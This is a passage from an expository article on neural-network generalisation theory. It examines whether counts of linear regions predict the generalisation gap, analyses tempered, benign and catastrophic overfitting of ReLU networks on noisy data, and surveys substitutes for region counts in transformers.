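The correlation shows that the number of regions can rank fully trained copies of a network well by their generalisation gap, but not that fewer regions cause the smaller gap. All 27 combinations differ in learning rate, batch size and weight decay, each of which could reduce the gap in some other way and lower the number of regions as a side effect. A more direct test would penalise the number of regions while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues suggest using the count to design new regularisers, but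 they have not tried it.

Their own measurements during training show that networks with fewer linear pieces do not always predict better. The table gives averages over the training settings for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Epoch | Regions | Generalisation gap (percentage points) | Correlation across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.14 | 11.2 | −0.53 |
| 60 | 3.10 | 18.2 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 30.4 | 0.98 |
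| 200 | 3.26 | 31.6 | 0.98 |

Between epochs 20 and 200, the gap almost tripled while the average number of regions rose by only 4%. The number of regions distinguishes between settings at the end of training, but it would not have revealed the growing gap.

Training on randomly cropped and flipped images, a form of data augmentation, had a similar effect. The relationship remained strong but shifted, so the same number of regions corresponded to a different accuracy. A classifier can also have a small gap and still predict poorly. For example, one that gives every image the same label has one region and practically no gap.

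### Joining noisy dots

The main objection to equating few pieces with good predictions concerns noisy data. Joining n noisy examples with straight lines copies the noise, even though it takes only about n pieces, which is usually close to the minimum for an exact fit. Mallinar and colleagues (2022) classify overfitting by what happens to the error as the amount of data grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it stays a limited amount above that value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit (or, in classification, becomes as bad as guessing).

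Joining the dots with straight lines leads to tempered overfitting. Each prediction is a weighted average of two neighbouring targets, so its error is of the same order as the noise. With noise of variance σ² and many examples, the mean squared distance from the true function is about ⅔σ², which is less than σ² because averaging two targets cancels part of the noise.

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, show that the network with the smallest weights can predict much worse than one that joins the dots. They study networks with one hidden layer, an unpenalised linear term and weight decay that includes the biases. Penalising the biases favours merging kinks. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and the training points are (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (0.2, 1), (1.2, 1), (1.3, 0) and (1.4, 0). Joining the dots gives a function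 with five pieces that never rises above 1. The fit with the smallest penalty has only four pieces, because it merges the two middle kinks into one at x = 0.7. But the steep lines on either side then continue until they meet at a height of 6. Between 0.2 and 1.2, the mean squared error of this fit is about 14, compared with 1 for joining the dots.

The spike is tall because the two outer gaps are much shorter than the middle one. If the training inputs fall at random, the probability that both outer gaps are shorter than a small fraction s of the average gap is about s². The height of the spike grows like 1/s, and its squared error like 1/s². Each tenfold decrease in s therefore adds about the same amount to the average squared error, which has no finite limit. The absolute error grows only like 1/s, so shorter gaps contribute less and less to its average.

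Joshi and colleagues prove results that match this estimate. With random inputs and Gaussian noise, the squared error of the smallest-weights fit grows without bound as the number of data points increases, so overfitting is catastrophic. With high probability, though, the absolute error stays within a constant factor of the noise. With evenly spaced inputs, the spikes can at most double the height of the function, and overfitting is tempered for both measures. The harm from overfitting therefore depends on the spacing of the inputs and the measure of error.

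If the penalty leaves out the biases, the four-piece and five-piece fits above both have the smallest penalty, but the four-piece fit predicts much worse.

Qiao and colleagues give an example in which more neurons improve predictions. They fitted 30 noisy points by adjusting only the output weights of random networks. With 30 neurons, barely enough for an exact fit, the function had very large errors between the points. With more neurons it became smoother, and overfitting changed from catastrophic to tempered. Large step sizes can also avoid the problem by preventing an exact fit, although Liang and colleagues show that this protection can fail for data on a sphere.

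### Wrong labels in classification

In classification, only the sign of the output matters, not the height of a spike. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* studies one-input networks trained with the logistic or exponential loss. The inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the true label is always 1, and each training label is wrong with probability p.

The number of pieces then has to grow, but only in proportion to n, so the counting argument still gives an upper limit of order √p on the error. This limit holds for every KKT point, the kind of solution that gradient flow approaches. The paper also proves a lower limit of order p⁵, so the error doesn't vanish with more data.

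For solutions that are at least local minima of the smallest-weights problem, the error is proportional to p. When a wrong label lies between two correct ones, the function is −1 at the wrong example and 1 at its neighbours, with straight lines between them, so it crosses zero halfway along each gap. Each such example therefore causes wrong predictions over a stretch of input space about one average gap long. With 10% wrong labels, these isolated examples alone lead to wrong predictions for about 8% of new inputs.

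Overfitting can be benign when the input dimension d is high. The paper proves that the error falls exponentially with d if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, d is at least of order n² (ignoring logarithms), p is small, and the weights are within a constant factor of the smallest possible. New inputs are then almost at right angles to every training example, so the parts of the function that fit the wrong labels hardly affect the predictions. The biases, which favour the majority label, decide the predictions instead.

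The biases are essential here. A neuron without a bias outputs zero on half of the sphere. If a network has two such neurons and fits even one wrong label, it can therefore be positive on at most half of the sphere, so its error is at least 50%.

In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign as the number of inputs grew. Networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons had almost the same error, although the wider networks can have far more pieces. With noise near 50%, the error stayed well above zero even at the largest number of inputs tested.

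### The simplest fit and the spikiest fit

Choosing the smallest network does not stop wrong labels from harming predictions either. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies deep networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the network needs up to about 0.47 extra weights per example to memorise which labels are wrong. The smallest network that fits the data therefore grows with the number of examples. With enough examples, it predicts about 18% of new noisy labels wrongly, while the lowest possible error rate is 10%.

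Harel and colleagues also show that a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training data does about equally well, even if it is much larger than necessary. Neither result involves gradient descent. According to the same paper, Buzaglo and colleagues had proved that such random networks predict well when the labels contain no noise and were generated by a small network. A network can thus fit the data and predict well without any preference from the training method.

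At the other extreme, a network can have a separate spike for every example and still approach the best possible error. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove this for gradient flow on data distributed uniformly on a sphere of fixed dimension. A small share of the neurons starts with ordinary Gaussian weights and learns the overall trend. The other neurons each start out active only on a tiny cap of the sphere, and together they fit the remaining noise.

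The caps shrink as the number of examples grows, so new inputs rarely fall on one. For 1,000 examples on a sphere in three dimensions, with targets between −1 and 1 and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem's settings limit the root-mean-square effect of all the spikes on new inputs to about 0.003. The number of pieces must grow with the number of noisy examples, but most pieces occupy almost no space.

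This result depends on the special starting weights, applies to the kernel regime, where the neurons hardly move, and needs a training time that grows like n³. But it shows that the width of the bends can matter more than their number.

### Accurate targets

Without noise, an exact fit does no harm, and the prediction error can be bounded regardless of the number of kinks. Suppose the targets come from a function whose slope never exceeds L, at n evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1. Hanin proves that every exact fit with the smallest weight-decay penalty (with unpenalised biases and a free linear term) is within 2L/n of the true function everywhere. With L = 1 and 100 examples, the error is at most 0.02.

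The proof uses Hanin's limit on steepness, which here means no such fit is steeper than L. Any new input is at most 1/n from the nearest example, so the fit and the true function can each change by at most L/n between those two points.

A smallest-penalty fit with a thousand kinks has the same error bound as one with the fewest kinks, because the argument uses only steepness. No method that uses only L and the training data can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. For random inputs, the bound grows by a factor of order log n, because some gaps between neighboring inputs are then longer than average.

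Noise in the targets removes the limit on steepness. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the inputs lie 1/n apart, the segments joining the data points have slopes of order σn. The same calculation then gives an error of order σ, however large n is, which agrees with Joshi and colleagues' finding of tempered overfitting for evenly spaced inputs.

### Networks without exact pieces

Most current large models have no linear pieces to count. Their activation functions, such as GELU and SwiGLU, curve smoothly, and their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Recent work on such models uses several substitutes for the count, and little of it concerns accuracy on new data.

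*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) measures how well the best linear map from input to output can replace each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that contains the activation function. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the best linear map explains 99.6% of the variation in the third block's output but only 22% in the ninth's. Pythia-160m is the same size and also uses GELU, but different blocks are close to linear, so training must determine much of the bending. This measure is closer to the absolute deviation of Gamba and colleagues than to a count of linear pieces, because it gives little weight to faint bends.

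*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) takes another approach, computing a linear map for one input at a time in models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. It writes GELU's output as GELU's input times a factor between 0 and 1, and keeps that factor fixed at its value for the given model input. In a ReLU network, the factor is 0 or 1 and stays the same throughout a piece, but with GELU it changes with every small change in the input, so each model input has its own map and there are no pieces to count.

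*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) is closest to the original question. It uses tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics suited to piecewise linear functions, to measure the largest number of flat pieces a transformer could have. It leaves out normalisation layers, which are not piecewise linear, and the effect of training, so its result is a maximum, like the exponential maximum for ReLU networks.

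The same-label count of Li and colleagues is the easiest to apply beyond ReLU networks, since it needs only the model's predictions. For EfficientNetB0, which normally uses a smooth activation function, the correlations were 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on ImageNet. But language models generate text instead of choosing among a few labels, and Li and colleagues leave that case for future work. Patel and Montúfar relate the density of bends to resistance against adversarial examples, but their definition also assumes piecewise linear activations.

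The counting argument applies to any description of a function in bits, so for large models compressibility is a more natural measure than the number of pieces. Research using these substitutes has not yet established whether gradient descent makes a large language model's function simpler in a way that improves its predictions.
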